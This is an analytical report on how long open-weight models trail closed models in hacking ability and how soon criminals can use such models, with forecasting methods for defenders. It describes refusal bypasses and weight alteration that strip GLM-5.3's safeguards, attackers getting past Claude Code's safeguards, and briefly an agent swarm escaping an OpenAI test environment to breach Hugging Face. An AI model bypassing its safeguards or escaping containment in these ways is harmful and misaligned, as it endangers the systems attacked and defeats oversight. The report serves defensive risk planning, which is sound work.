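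When an open-weight developer delays a release, the lag grows by the length of the delay. Z.ai's two-week delay for safety accounted for about a tenth of the time open-weight models took to match Mythos Preview's exploit skills.

Developers could have a commercial reason to delay releasing weights for longer, because publishing them lets other firms sell access to the model. According to The Insider, Kimi K3 was so popular that Moonshot had to stop accepting new users for lack of computing power. Moonshot could keep more of the revenue from such demand by buying chips and withholding the next model's weights. But a company that can't get enough chips may prefer customers to run its model elsewhere rather than choose a rival's. Sanctions for distillation would also matter, though it is hard to tell whether they would make a Chinese developer more cautious or give it less to lose.

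Withholding a model's weights lengthens the lag more when other open-weight developers are further behind. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.2 private in June, DeepSeek V4-Pro would have remained the best open-weight model on AISI's short tasks, and the lag that day would have been almost seven months instead of four. No other open-weight developer was close to matching GLM-5.3, since Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both scored zero on Anthropic's harder exploit benchmark. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.3, the lag on that skill would have kept growing until another company caught up.

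### Whether past lags predict the next one

Forecasts from mid-2026 were soon outdated. In July, SC Media reported that Anthropic expected many other companies to develop models like Mythos within six to twelve months. In the same article, Dennison said of Mythos's exploit building that "Nothing open-weight is close to that". GLM-5.3's weights were released the following month. AISI's measured range would have been a better guide in this case.

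Some measurements suggest that the lag is stable. The Decoder reports that CAISI's chart of American and Chinese models since early 2025 has two rising lines, with the Chinese one consistently behind. CAISI also put GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 both about four months behind the frontier. A stable lag is plausible because the leader's progress gives followers stronger models to learn from and shows them that what they are attempting is possible.

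Performance on a whole simulated attack would be a good test of whether the lag is stable. In May, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed one such attack, The Last Ones, in six of ten attempts. If the lag is stable at four to seven months, an open-weight model released between mid-September and mid-December 2026 should be able to match that result. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July, completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

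AISI's figures for the lag fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026, which gives some support to those who expect it to shrink. The lag may be shorter still on some tasks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) cites an evaluation in which, on structured security tasks, Kimi 2.5 was competitive with closed models released only one to two months earlier, although it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of AiEnsured, told NDTV that the gap was "collapsing exponentially" and that "soon there won't be a gap at all".

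Two overlapping ranges are too little to establish an exponential trend. The midpoint of the range fell by about two and a half months in a year. At that rate, the lag would reach zero around the middle of 2028, but the later estimates for GLM-5.3 show no further fall. CAISI put its lag at four months, and Epoch AI's Barry put it at six to seven. A lag of zero would also require open-weight developers to reach new capabilities first, and being able to catch up cheaply does not help them do that. The case that the lag is shrinking would be much stronger if several successive releases had shorter lags on private tests, and if the same happened on cyber ranges, where the evidence of catching up is weakest.

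The lag could instead grow because the closed frontier is speeding up, as AISI's falling estimates of the doubling time suggest. Open-weight developers have kept up so far, but they might not if the leading laboratories start to gain a lot from using their own models for research.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how this could happen. AI systems that can do AI research improve the software used to build their successors, which then do the research better. The process can accelerate without new chips if a given increase in research effort yields a more than proportional improvement in software. Epoch AI reports that some estimates meet this condition and others do not. It adds that progress may also require ever larger training runs, which would make runaway acceleration less likely. The need for larger runs would not necessarily help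 followers, because the leading laboratories have the most compute.

Followers can also use AI for research, with open-weight models and whatever closed models they can buy. The leaders would increase their lead only if their unreleased models were much more useful for research than the models available to everyone else, or if they had far more chips to run them on. Holding back their best models for longer would increase the advantage they get from having more useful models.

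If the closed frontier sped up, the measured lag would not grow at first. Suppose open-weight models are five months behind when the closed frontier's rate of progress doubles, and open-weight developers continue at their old pace. For the next five months, each new open-weight model matches a closed model from before the change, so the measured lag stays at five months while the gap in ability doubles. The lag then starts to rise, reaching eight and a half months a year after the change.

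Evaluators who want an early sign of a growing lag should compare the best open-weight and closed models available at the same time, for example by how often each completes a cyber range. If the gap in capability widens from one release to the next, the lag in months will probably grow too, unless open-weight developers also speed up.

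## From downloadable weights to criminal use

Before criminals can benefit from an open-weight model that matches a closed one in a test, someone has to get past the model's refusals, run it on suitable computers, build a usable tool around it and fit that tool into an operation that makes money. Refusals delay an attacker by a few days at most. The other steps probably take a beginner much longer than an established gang, and the last one is the hardest to time because outsiders can't observe it.

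### Getting past refusals

GLM-5.3 usually refuses when someone openly asks for help with an attack. It refused more than 90% of the time on two of the three sets of harmful requests that Anthropic used. Tom's Hardware describes that as comparable to Anthropic's own models.

Those refusals were easy to get around. Kumari breaks down Anthropic's range of 64% to 100%. One simple method got the model to comply with a malicious request 64% of the time, another worked 92% of the time, and a copy with altered weights complied in every case tested. Fasano and colleagues report that these attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on, partly because nobody outside Anthropic has Claude's weights to alter.

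The altered copy's refusal rate fell to about 3% on one of three sets of requests and 2% on another, while its general scientific ability stayed broadly the same. Tom's Hardware gives a refusal rate of 6% for the altered GLM-5.3, which may be an average over all three sets, and 14% for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. Science questions don't measure hacking skill, so the alteration could still have reduced it.

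A criminal does not have to do this work, because several developers released altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch. Tom's Hardware notes that such copies are common on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and that people make them mainly for simulated security exercises.

Many attackers may not need an altered copy. The officially released GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks that the security company Irregular gave it, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic found a refusal rate of over 90%, but both results could be right if Irregular's tasks looked like ordinary security testing and Anthropic's requests were openly harmful. Professional testers and criminals ask for much the same help, and a model running on a private machine cannot reliably tell them apart.

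Z.ai's delay in releasing the weights therefore held criminals up for two weeks and, judging by Anthropic's results, very little longer.

### Running the model and building a tool

GLM-5.3 needs enormous computing power to run at a workable speed, and in *The Age of Autonomous Attacks is Here* (2026), Flare expects the criminal groups that can afford to host it to benefit first. Flare sells information about criminal activity, so it profits when companies worry about crime, but its expectation is reasonable.

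How a criminal hosts the model also determines who can stop them. A group can avoid the setup work by paying a company that already runs the model, but that company can then monitor the group and close its account. The $20.40 figure for Anthropic's Chrome exploit, for example, is based on the prices Z.ai charges for access through its own service, so a criminal who paid that price would be a Z.ai customer. Only a group that runs the weights on machines it controls can't be monitored or cut off by a provider, and that setup usually costs more at the start.

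Building a tool means building or adapting a harness. Two research teams' publication dates give some upper limits on how long this takes. Anthropic published its browser exploit, made from previously unknown flaws, 32 days after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. The model worked on it over the course of a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. Epoch AI published its Firefox attacks 63 days after the release. Both teams had far more skill and money than a low-resource criminal.

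An attacker who already has a harness could adopt a new model much faster. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an operator who ran attacks with a program called Hermes Agent and used DeepSeek for the reasoning. Someone with a system like that may be able to switch to a new model in hours, although getting good results would probably take some tuning.

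### Making money from it

A working exploit does not make an attacker money by itself. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, uses the Firefox attack as an example. The attacker still needs a website that carries the exploit and visitors who load it, and then has to turn the stolen files or passwords into money.

Established criminals already have much of this. Lawfare describes SocGholish, a network that used compromised WordPress sites to spread malware disguised as software updates, until an international police operation disrupted it. A gang with such a network could presumably deliver a browser exploit through the same sites. A newcomer would have to build a network or pay for access to one.

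The criminal economy also includes brokers who sell access to company networks, payment services, and markets for hacking tools. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds most of this economy back. He expects the larger change to come from privately run AI that helps with many tasks at once, letting one person supervise a team of hacking agents that break into networks, keep their access and spread. If he is right, matching Mythos Preview at building exploits matters less to most criminals than completing whole attacks reliably, where open-weight models have trailed the most.

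Flare's account of how companies get hacked supports this. Previously unknown flaws have led to few major breaches compared with phishing and stolen passwords. Criminals can already buy hundreds of thousands of working logins to company networks, but few people have the skill to turn a login into a profitable attack. A stolen login could give Kimi K3 the initial access it needs to attack a small, weakly defended network, although the model completed AISI's simulated attack in only one of ten attempts.

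| Step after the weights are released | Time needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Get past refusals | From no time to a few days | Altered copies of GLM-5.3 appeared within days |
| Host the model | Probably days, for a group that can pay | Estimate |
| Build a tool | Probably hours to days with an existing harness; at most 32 and 63 days for two research teams | Estimate; Anthropic and Epoch AI |
| Fit it into a paying operation | Unknown; shortest for established gangs | No measured case |

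The conversion time can be shorter than the sum of these times because the steps can overlap. A ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, can build its harness and choose its victims while still using an older model, so conversion might take only days after a new release. A criminal with few resources may have to wait until somebody packages the model into a tool and sells it, which could take months.

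### Criminal interest and actual attacks

The clearest evidence about criminals comes from Axios, which reported in June 2026 that hackers were discussing GLM-5.2 in Russian-language forums the week after its release. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that they were discussing how easily they could bypass the model's limits for hacking tasks. Screenshots shared with Axios include claims of success. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in July and found its safeguards and security "mixed".

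The forum posts are good evidence that criminals were interested in the model within days, and fair evidence that some had tried it. They are poor evidence of successful attacks, because posters may exaggerate and the posts Axios describes do not identify a victim. Baker said that many of the AI-made exploits and malicious programs researchers had found in real use were not very good, and that the skill needed to use AI at a much larger scale "has not caught up with the desire to do so".

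Roye Bass of the anti-ransomware company Halcyon expected criminals to use GLM-5.2 to write phishing emails and fraud scripts. Some had been buying custom malicious models, prompts that defeat safeguards, and stolen access to closed services from other criminals. They could now download GLM-5.2 and make their own versions, which would save them money and end their dependence on providers. But much weaker models can also write a convincing phishing email, so this kind of use would be poor evidence of when criminals gained the advanced skills that evaluators test.

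Unit 42's case is stronger evidence that an attacker used a particular model. The operator's agent accidentally started a file server in its home directory, which let Unit 42 read its session logs and configuration files. These showed that the operator combined several AI platforms and relied mainly on DeepSeek during the attack phase. They don't show how much DeepSeek added to what the operator could already do. The operator was also not a typical beginner, since they were able to connect several AI systems into one attack tool.

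DeepSeek sells access to its models and also publishes their weights, so a report that an attacker "used DeepSeek" does not necessarily mean the attacker ran a private copy. The distinction matters when working out when a finding starts to apply to people no provider can cut off.

### State-linked groups

Investigators have described state-linked groups' use of open-weight models in more detail. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research company, obtained scripts and logs showing that hackers affiliated with the Chinese government had used DeepSeek throughout their operations, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. One group, Grimfengxi, used it to write exploit code, and another, Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that TeamT5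 thought was probably DeepSeek.

TeamT5 also says that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their number of attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malware. The logs are good evidence that the groups used AI, but not that AI caused the whole increase, because the groups might also have hired more people or received more orders. TeamT5 could not always identify which model a group had used.

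Cost also seems to influence which models the groups choose. TeamT5 says hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is cheap, fairly capable and has weak safeguards, although other Chinese models are more powerful. It had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, which it believes is too expensive for hackers to run. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also far cheaper to run than GLM-5.2 on AISI's simulated network. If even state-linked groups choose the cheaper model, many low-resource criminals will probably do the same. They would get a new capability only when an affordable model has it, which may be well after the first open-weight model matches the closed frontier.

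These cases are weaker evidence about whether low-resource criminals can use the models, because the same tool could help an experienced team double its output and still be of little use to a beginner.

However, skills and tools can move from one kind of attacker to another. NDTV reports that the security company CyCraft found thousands of screenshots from a Chinese start-up with about ten employees that built hacking software for sale. The start-up charged 300,000 to 500,000 yuan ($44,500 to $74,000) and sold to at least four hacking groups, including one whose activity overlaps with that of a group the US government considers state-backed. Few low-resource criminals could pay that much, but another small team could do the difficult work once and sell the result to several groups of ordinary criminals at a lower price.

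### Ways to get the capability earlier

Criminals don't always have to wait for an open-weight model that matches the closed frontier. They can misuse a closed service, steal someone's account or obtain a closed model's weights.

CyCraft's start-up used ChatGPT to help build software for decrypting a stolen Signal message database during an attack on a Western think tank. According to TeamT5, a group called Slime22 got past the safeguards of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and used it to move through the network of a Taiwanese technology company. Anthropic said that Chinese state-backed hackers had used the same tool in September 2025 in attacks on 30 organisations, with little human involvement. These attackers all used closed models, so they did not need open-weight models of equal capability.

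If an attacker can get past a closed model's safeguards, a finding about that model's hacking capability can apply to them as soon as they have an account. But the provider can still intervene, so the attacker may lose the capability in the middle of an operation.

Criminals also trade stolen API keys, codes that let software use a paying customer's account. An ordinary customer's key gives the thief the same restricted model that the customer has, at the customer's expense. A key belonging to an approved security company could be far more valuable, because developers offer such companies models or abilities that they withhold from the public. The developer can cancel a key once it notices the theft, but the thief may complete an attack before then.

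Leaked weights would be the most serious case, because the developer would lose control of them as completely as if it had published them. If Mythos Preview's weights had leaked publicly 30 days after its announcement, anyone able to host the model would have had it 113 days before the release of GLM-5.3's weights. A thief might instead keep the weights secret. The thief, perhaps a state service, would then have the model's capability early, while other criminals would still be waiting for a public release.

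### Whether harm followed GLM-5.3

By October 2026, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month, and Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the warnings about such models looked wrong. If Mythos Preview had accidentally become open-weight in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected a clear increase in security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends, not a sudden change in the level of risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same capability threshold and there was little public sign that much had changed.

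Lambert was answering strong claims. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos Preview would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had warned that the consequences "could be severe" if such capabilities spread. The blogger Zvi had argued in *Claude Mythos #2* that the model was too dangerous to release widely until the most important software was much better protected. Others doubted these claims from the start. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus guessed that the model was probably not as bad as people said, though he had not been able to use it and thought it might still do great damage.

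About eight weeks after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, several serious vulnerabilities were disclosed in a week that some people called "Black October". They included a flaw known as PHP2Shell and problems in GitLab, a service that companies use to store and manage code. Days later, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because of a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

On 30 October, Lambert said he largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it. He admitted he should have explained what he meant by "fine", and was no longer sure it was the right word for an expensive change that would be forced on the whole software industry. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability. But he still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder to keep people secure and public infrastructure failing. He thought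 the trouble so far had been confined to organisations running large digital products.

Some critics told Lambert that people in AI safety had never predicted a true disaster. He replied that what mattered was how others, including the federal government, had understood them. His reply is a fair complaint about the public debate, but it doesn't help test the original claims. A mild outcome cannot refute Anthropic's statement that the consequences "could be severe". Wiblin came closer to making a prediction, but he didn't say how much damage would count as a disaster or how soon it would happen. Lambert's claim has the same weakness, since he allowed for more incidents without saying how many would prove him wrong.

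A quiet first month was also weak evidence against the pessimists, because turning downloadable weights into criminal use can take longer than that. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an open Mythos-class model had a 30% chance of causing a visible disaster within five weeks if the pessimists were right, and a 2% chance if they were wrong. Someone who gave the pessimists' view a 50% chance of being right and then saw no disaster should lower that only to about 42%. A quiet year would be much stronger evidence.

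August is also an imperfect guide to what would have happened in April, because defenders had spent the months in between using Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted partners, and had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If they fixed many of the worst ones, software was safer when GLM-5.3 came out than it would have been if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 may also have been weaker overall than Mythos Preview, since Epoch AI's broader hacking index put it level with older closed models. Both points weaken Lambert's argument about April, but they count less against his judgement that GLM-5.3 itself had not caused a disaster by early October.

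### What investigators can attribute to open-weight models

The Black October disclosures do not by themselves show that open-weight models caused harm. A disclosure means somebody has found and reported a flaw, not that a criminal has exploited it. Defenders searching with closed models would also produce a wave of disclosures, and the 10,000 vulnerabilities from Project Glasswing show how large one could be. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that the people who respond to cyberattacks were under strain, but he interprets the strain as a sign that the system was working.

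The suspected theft at Binance has no established connection to an open-weight model either. Lambert points out that the cryptocurrency industry has a long history of large thefts, so thefts there are a poor indicator of whether AI has caused new harm.

Proof that AI carried out an attack would not show whether the model was closed or open-weight. Flare describes how a swarm of agents broke out of an OpenAI test environment in July and breached Hugging Face. Those agents ran on closed models, and no criminal was directing them. Timing is also weak evidence of which kind of model was used, because Anthropic released two closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, between GLM-5.3's release and Black October.

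Investigators can attribute an attack with more confidence when they recover the attacker's files, as Unit 42 did, or obtain logs, as TeamT5 did. Such evidence comes mostly from attackers who made mistakes. A careful criminal running a private copy of an open-weight model leaves no record with any AI provider, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic may notice similar misuse of its own service. Counts of known cases will therefore tend to understate the use of open-weight models relative to closed ones.

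The available cases support the claims that attackers have used DeepSeek models in real operations and that criminals were interested in GLM-5.2 within days of its release. They do not establish that GLM-5.3 caused October's wave of disclosures, or that it let criminals with few resources carry out attacks they could not have managed before.

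## Working out when a closed-model finding applies to unrestricted actors

Criminals who run private copies of a model leave few traces, so a defender who waits for a proven case will probably start too late. The alternative is to estimate the date in advance from the closed model's results:

date of availability = date first shown + waiting time

date of criminal use = date of availability + conversion time

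window left = relevant date − today

A hospital mostly needs the date of criminal use, while a developer deciding how long to keep restrictions on its own model needs the date of availability. Testing a closed model doesn't change either date, but every month spent on testing and writing up the results leaves less time before them.

The open-weight date matters most for ordinary criminals. In an assessment of the threat up to 2027, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects only highly capable states to use AI to its full potential in advanced attacks in the near term. The NCSC is almost certain that most other groups will use or adapt commercial and open-source models.

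### What AISI found with Zero Energy

AISI's Zero Energy range is a good example because the result is recent and the NCSC has published a forecast based on it. The range simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrator control of its research section. Help Net Security reports that AISI gave them only this goal.

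Mathur reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, with one run cut short by an unrelated infrastructure fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability, but they are also compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

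Several features of the test made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A configuration error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, so they effectively began as attackers already inside the network. Automated software protected individual machines, but no security team was watching. AISI also had to turn off a Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services.

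Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* similarly found that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but it did not succeed against fully hardened targets in Irregular's own tests.

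The date to estimate is therefore when a downloadable model can take over a fairly well-secured network from a position inside it, with no defenders responding. Zero Energy provides little evidence about the separate question of when criminals will be able to break into any company they like. However, AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", since a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the model could all improve it.

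### Dates for an open-weight match

Citing AISI's reporting, Haigh puts the lag at four to six months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, the day the company began rolling out the model. Adding four to six months to that date gives a range of 3 January to 3 March 2027.

AISI published its result on 1 December, 89 days after the rollout. By then, nearly three quarters of a four-month wait, or about half of a six-month one, had passed. That left readers between 33 and 92 days until an open-weight match.

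The answer depends on the starting date, and there are four plausible candidates.

| Start of the count | Event | Four months later | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early August 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out its highest level of hacking capability for Astra | Early December 2026 | Early February 2027 |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI starts rolling out GPT-6 Astra | 3 January 2027 | 3 March 2027 |
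| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI publishes its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 March 2027 | 17 May 2027 |
| 1 December 2026 | AISI publishes the Zero Energy result | 1 April 2027 | 1 June 2027 |

September, when OpenAI released Astra, is the right start for this lag because AISI measures from one release to another. OpenAI had strong preliminary results about four weeks earlier, in August, but adding AISI's lag to that date would put the result too early. A count from August would need a lag that is also measured from a lab's internal results.

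The November date, from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), suits a planner who cares about speed and price, since GPT-6.2 Astra needed about a third of the time. But GPT-6 Astra could already solve the range, so the lag for that ability began in September. Someone who reads the news in December could easily make the mistake of adding four to six months to AISI's publication date, which puts the open-weight match almost three months too late.

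Haigh wrote that open models will likely have capabilities comparable to Astra's "during 2027". This agrees with the calculation, but it covers a whole year, so an organisation that planned for the end of that year could be ten to twelve months late. The looser wording may still be wise, because AISI measured its lags on models that had caught up with the closed frontier of early 2026, before that frontier started to improve so quickly.

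No open-weight result on Zero Energy was available in early December to test either estimate. AISI reported only on OpenAI's models and said it expected to test those of other laboratories. Indirect evidence suggests that the January estimate is early. Kimi K3 was well behind GPT-5.6 Sol on The Last Ones, an easier range, and GPT-5.6 Sol still failed every attempt at Zero Energy. An open-weight developer would therefore need a model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

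### Choosing the lag that fits the finding

A planner needs the lag for the skill that a finding depends on, because a single lag will be too long for some findings and too short for others. Haigh's figure of four to six months covers hacking in general, while Zero Energy tests whole intrusions. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, according to Kumari, but finished few of Irregular's whole attacks, according to Help Net Security.

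In an invented example, evaluators test a closed model released on 1 March and publish two findings on 1 June. The first is that the model can write a working exploit for a known flaw, a short task that an attacker can easily retry. The second is that it can carry out a whole intrusion seven times out of ten. The waiting time is four months for the exploit and ten for the intrusion. The second wait is longer because open-weight models trail further on long attacks and further still on reliability, and because criminals need longer to build an operation around a whole intrusion.

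| | Exploit for a known flaw | Whole intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Date first shown | 1 March | 1 March |
| Waiting time | 4 months | 10 months |
| Date of availability | 1 July | 1 January |
| Conversion time | 1 month | 3 months |
| Date of criminal use | 1 August | 1 April |
| Window left on 1 June | 2 months | 10 months |

The two findings come from the same model on the same day, but the dates of criminal use are eight months apart. A planner who used an average lag of five and a half months for both would expect an open-weight match in mid-August, which is six weeks too late for the exploit and four and a half months too early for the intrusion.

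How reliable the model has to be depends on how many targets the attacker can try. A gang that can try a hundred small companies may need only the first open-weight model that can complete an attack at all, while a gang that has chosen a particular hospital has to wait for a model closer to Astra's reliability.

For Zero Energy, AISI's lag of almost seven months on whole attacks points to early April 2027. Matching a closed model's reliability could take longer. If no open-weight model had equalled Mythos Preview's success rate on The Last Ones by 1 December, that wait had already lasted nearly eight months. Eight months from GPT-6 Astra's rollout is May. April or May is therefore a better central estimate than January to March, although GLM-5.3's jump in exploit building shows that a match can come sooner than earlier open-weight results suggest.

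Many attacks need several skills at once. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of decisions to publish weights, shows that an actor who needs several things together must wait for the last one. In Irregular's results on short exercises, GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated network attacks (from 94% to 100%) and in finding and exploiting flaws (from 85% to 100%), but barely improved in avoiding detection (from 51% to 52%). If a criminal plan depends on avoiding detection, the lag between closed and open-weight models has not yet started for that plan, because no closed model in these results can do this reliably.

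Some tests can't measure the lag because they are too easy or too hard to separate the models. The Next Web reports that in Booz Allen's experiments, every model, open or closed, scored near the maximum on a flaw the testers had planted, while all nine frontier models scored zero on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large piece of software. Open-weight models tied with closed ones in both tests, but neither tie means that they had caught up.

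### Replacing the date with probabilities

An estimate given as a single date doesn't show how wrong it could be. Two models released in 2026 solved Zero Energy, although AISI had predicted that none would, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," said Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. AISI had built the range and had access to unreleased models, so planners with less information should expect errors at least as large.

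The lag estimates have also changed. Haigh's December estimate was a month shorter than the one an AISI official gave in June, as Figueiredo reported, and this difference moves the forecast a month earlier.

Commey treats the arrival of an adequate substitute as a random event with a constant rate λ, so the probability that it has arrived by time t is

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

This makes it easy to combine routes, because their rates can be added. If the average wait is 8 months for an open-weight match and 40 months for a leak of a closed model's weights, the average wait for whichever comes first is 1 / (1/8 + 1/40), or about 6.7 months.

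But a constant rate fits open-weight releases badly. It makes a match in the first week after a closed model's release as likely as one in any later week that begins without a match, although developers need time to train. A curve that starts near zero, rises to a peak and then has a long tail is more realistic. One such curve is the lognormal. Suppose a planner thinks that the median wait for a match with GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy is 7 months, with a 10% chance that it takes less than 4. Then

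P(T ≤ t) = Φ( ln(t / 7) / 0.437 )

where t is in months and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The value 0.437 is the spread that makes the chance of a match within 4 months come out at 10%. There is an even chance of a match by 3 April 2027, a 75% chance by the middle of June and a 90% chance by September. The inputs are judgements. Seven months is roughly AISI's lag for whole attacks, and 4 is the short end of its range.

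The choice of curve matters a lot for early dates. With the same median of 7 months, a constant rate gives a 10% chance of a match by 5 October 2026, 32 days after the rollout, while the lognormal curve doesn't reach 10% until 3 January 2027.

To estimate probabilities for criminal use, the planner also has to add an uncertain conversion time. Adding the 10th percentile of the wait to the 10th percentile of the conversion time gives a date that is too early for the 10th percentile of the total, because if the two are independent, the chance that both fall within their fastest tenth is 1%. The planner can instead draw thousands of random pairs of waits and conversion times, add each pair and take the percentiles of the totals. For an established gang that has its tools ready, conversion may take only days, so the date of availability is close enough.

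### How early to be ready

An organisation wastes money if it is ready too early and is exposed if it is ready too late. Let a be the cost of each month early, b the cost of each month late, and F(t) the probability that the capability has arrived by date t.

Consider postponing readiness by one month from date t. If the capability hasn't arrived, which has probability 1 − F(t), the organisation saves a. If it has arrived, which has probability F(t), the organisation loses b. Postponing is worthwhile as long as the expected saving is larger than the expected loss. The best date is where the two are equal:

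a × (1 − F(t)) = b × F(t)

which gives

F(t) = a / (a + b)

The organisation should therefore be ready by the date at which the chance of earlier arrival equals a / (a + b). If being late is nine times as bad as being early, that chance is 1/10, so the date is the 10th percentile of possible arrival dates. Operations researchers use the same rule to decide how much stock a shop should order when it doesn't know the demand.

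Suppose it would cost a hospital $20,000 a month to run new defences before they are needed. If criminals have the capability and the defences aren't running, the hospital faces a 3% chance each month of an attack that costs $6 million, which is an expected loss of $180,000 a month. That is 9 times the monthly cost of running the defences early, so the hospital should aim for the 10th percentile. The table applies the rule to the illustrative curve for Zero Energy.

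| Cost of a late month, relative to an early one | Percentile | Wait from 3 September 2026 | Ready by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50th | 7.0 months | 3 April 2027 |
| 3 times | 25th | 5.2 months | 9 February 2027 |
| 9 times | 10th | 4.0 months | 3 January 2027 |
| 19 times | 5th | 3.4 months | 16 December 2026 |
| 99 times | 1st | 2.5 months | 19 November 2026 |

The last date fell 12 days before AISI published its result. An organisation with so much to lose would have missed that date if it had waited for the publication, and the best it could do in December was to start immediately.

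The table gives the dates by which the work must be finished. A hospital that needs four months to replace an old system by 3 January has to start by 3 September, the day OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra. Organisations with slow projects have to act on forecasts of what the next closed model will do, because the test results arrive too late for them.

Few organisations know b accurately, but a rough estimate is enough for the rule. Raising the ratio from 3 to 19 moves the date by only 55 days. Switching from the lognormal curve to a constant rate moves the 10th percentile by about 90 days, so a planner with limited time should refine the forecast rather than the cost figures.

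The rule also assumes that costs build up evenly. Better defences also help against today's attackers, which lowers the real cost of being early, and a loss that would close the hospital for good is worse than its dollar value suggests. Both are reasons to choose an earlier date than the table gives.

### Events that call for a new estimate

A planner can update the estimate even when nothing happens, because the absence of a match is also evidence. On the illustrative curve, if there is still no match by 3 March 2027, the median moves from early April to late May. The 10th percentile would then be only about two weeks away, so a hospital with the costs above would have little reason to relax.

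New open-weight models are the most obvious reason to recalculate, but a release doesn't necessarily mean that a closed-model finding now applies to unrestricted actors. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, the first open-weight model from the company Reflection, as competitive with larger models such as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 had already overtaken GLM-5.2 at hacking, so Beam is unlikely to change the date for Zero Energy. The technical report includes an outside hacking evaluation by Irregular, and a planner should look at results like that before the general scores.

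The release of a stronger closed model starts a new waiting period only for capabilities that earlier models lacked. GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November didn't postpone the date on which an open-weight model might match GPT-6 Astra, and may have brought it forward if other developers can train their models on the newer model's outputs. OpenAI says it strengthened protections against this kind of unauthorised distillation, in a statement Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The next few open-weight releases will be better evidence than that statement of whether those protections lengthen the wait.

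Corrections to the original test can change the finding. AISI plans a version of Zero Energy with two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside. Suppose GPT-6 Astra fails from outside and a newer model succeeds in February 2027. The waiting time for breaking in from outside would then start in February, five months after the waiting time for taking over the network from inside.

The publication of an effective harness justifies recalculating as much as a release of weights does. If a closed model's weights leak publicly, the wait for a comparable open-weight model is over and only the conversion time remains. A confirmed criminal case replaces the forecast of first criminal use with a latest possible date, since the first use can't have happened after that case.

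### Open-weight models as the baseline for a new release

Developers can also run the comparison in reverse. If people can already download a model with a certain hacking ability, another model with the same ability may add little risk. In earlier work cited by Commey, Kapoor and colleagues argue that the risk of an open model must be measured against its substitutes.

In Commey's model, publishing weights adds less for actors who would soon have found a substitute anyway. If a release gives an actor useful capability q, the expected gain at time t, compared with withholding the weights, is

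q × e^(−λt)

where λ is again the rate at which that actor finds substitutes. With Commey's baseline rates, sophisticated adversaries find one after an average of 1.05 years and ordinary defenders after 1.43 years. One year after a release, the expected gain is about 39% of q for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders. For opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other route, it is close to the whole of q. The rates are assumptions, but the pattern is useful. The argument that attackers would get the capability anyway is strongest for state services and weakest for low-resource criminals.

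The argument that a closed-model finding applies to low-resource criminals becomes much stronger once an equivalent open-weight model exists. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking capability available to malicious actors. A second model with the same abilities, price and safeguards would add far less.

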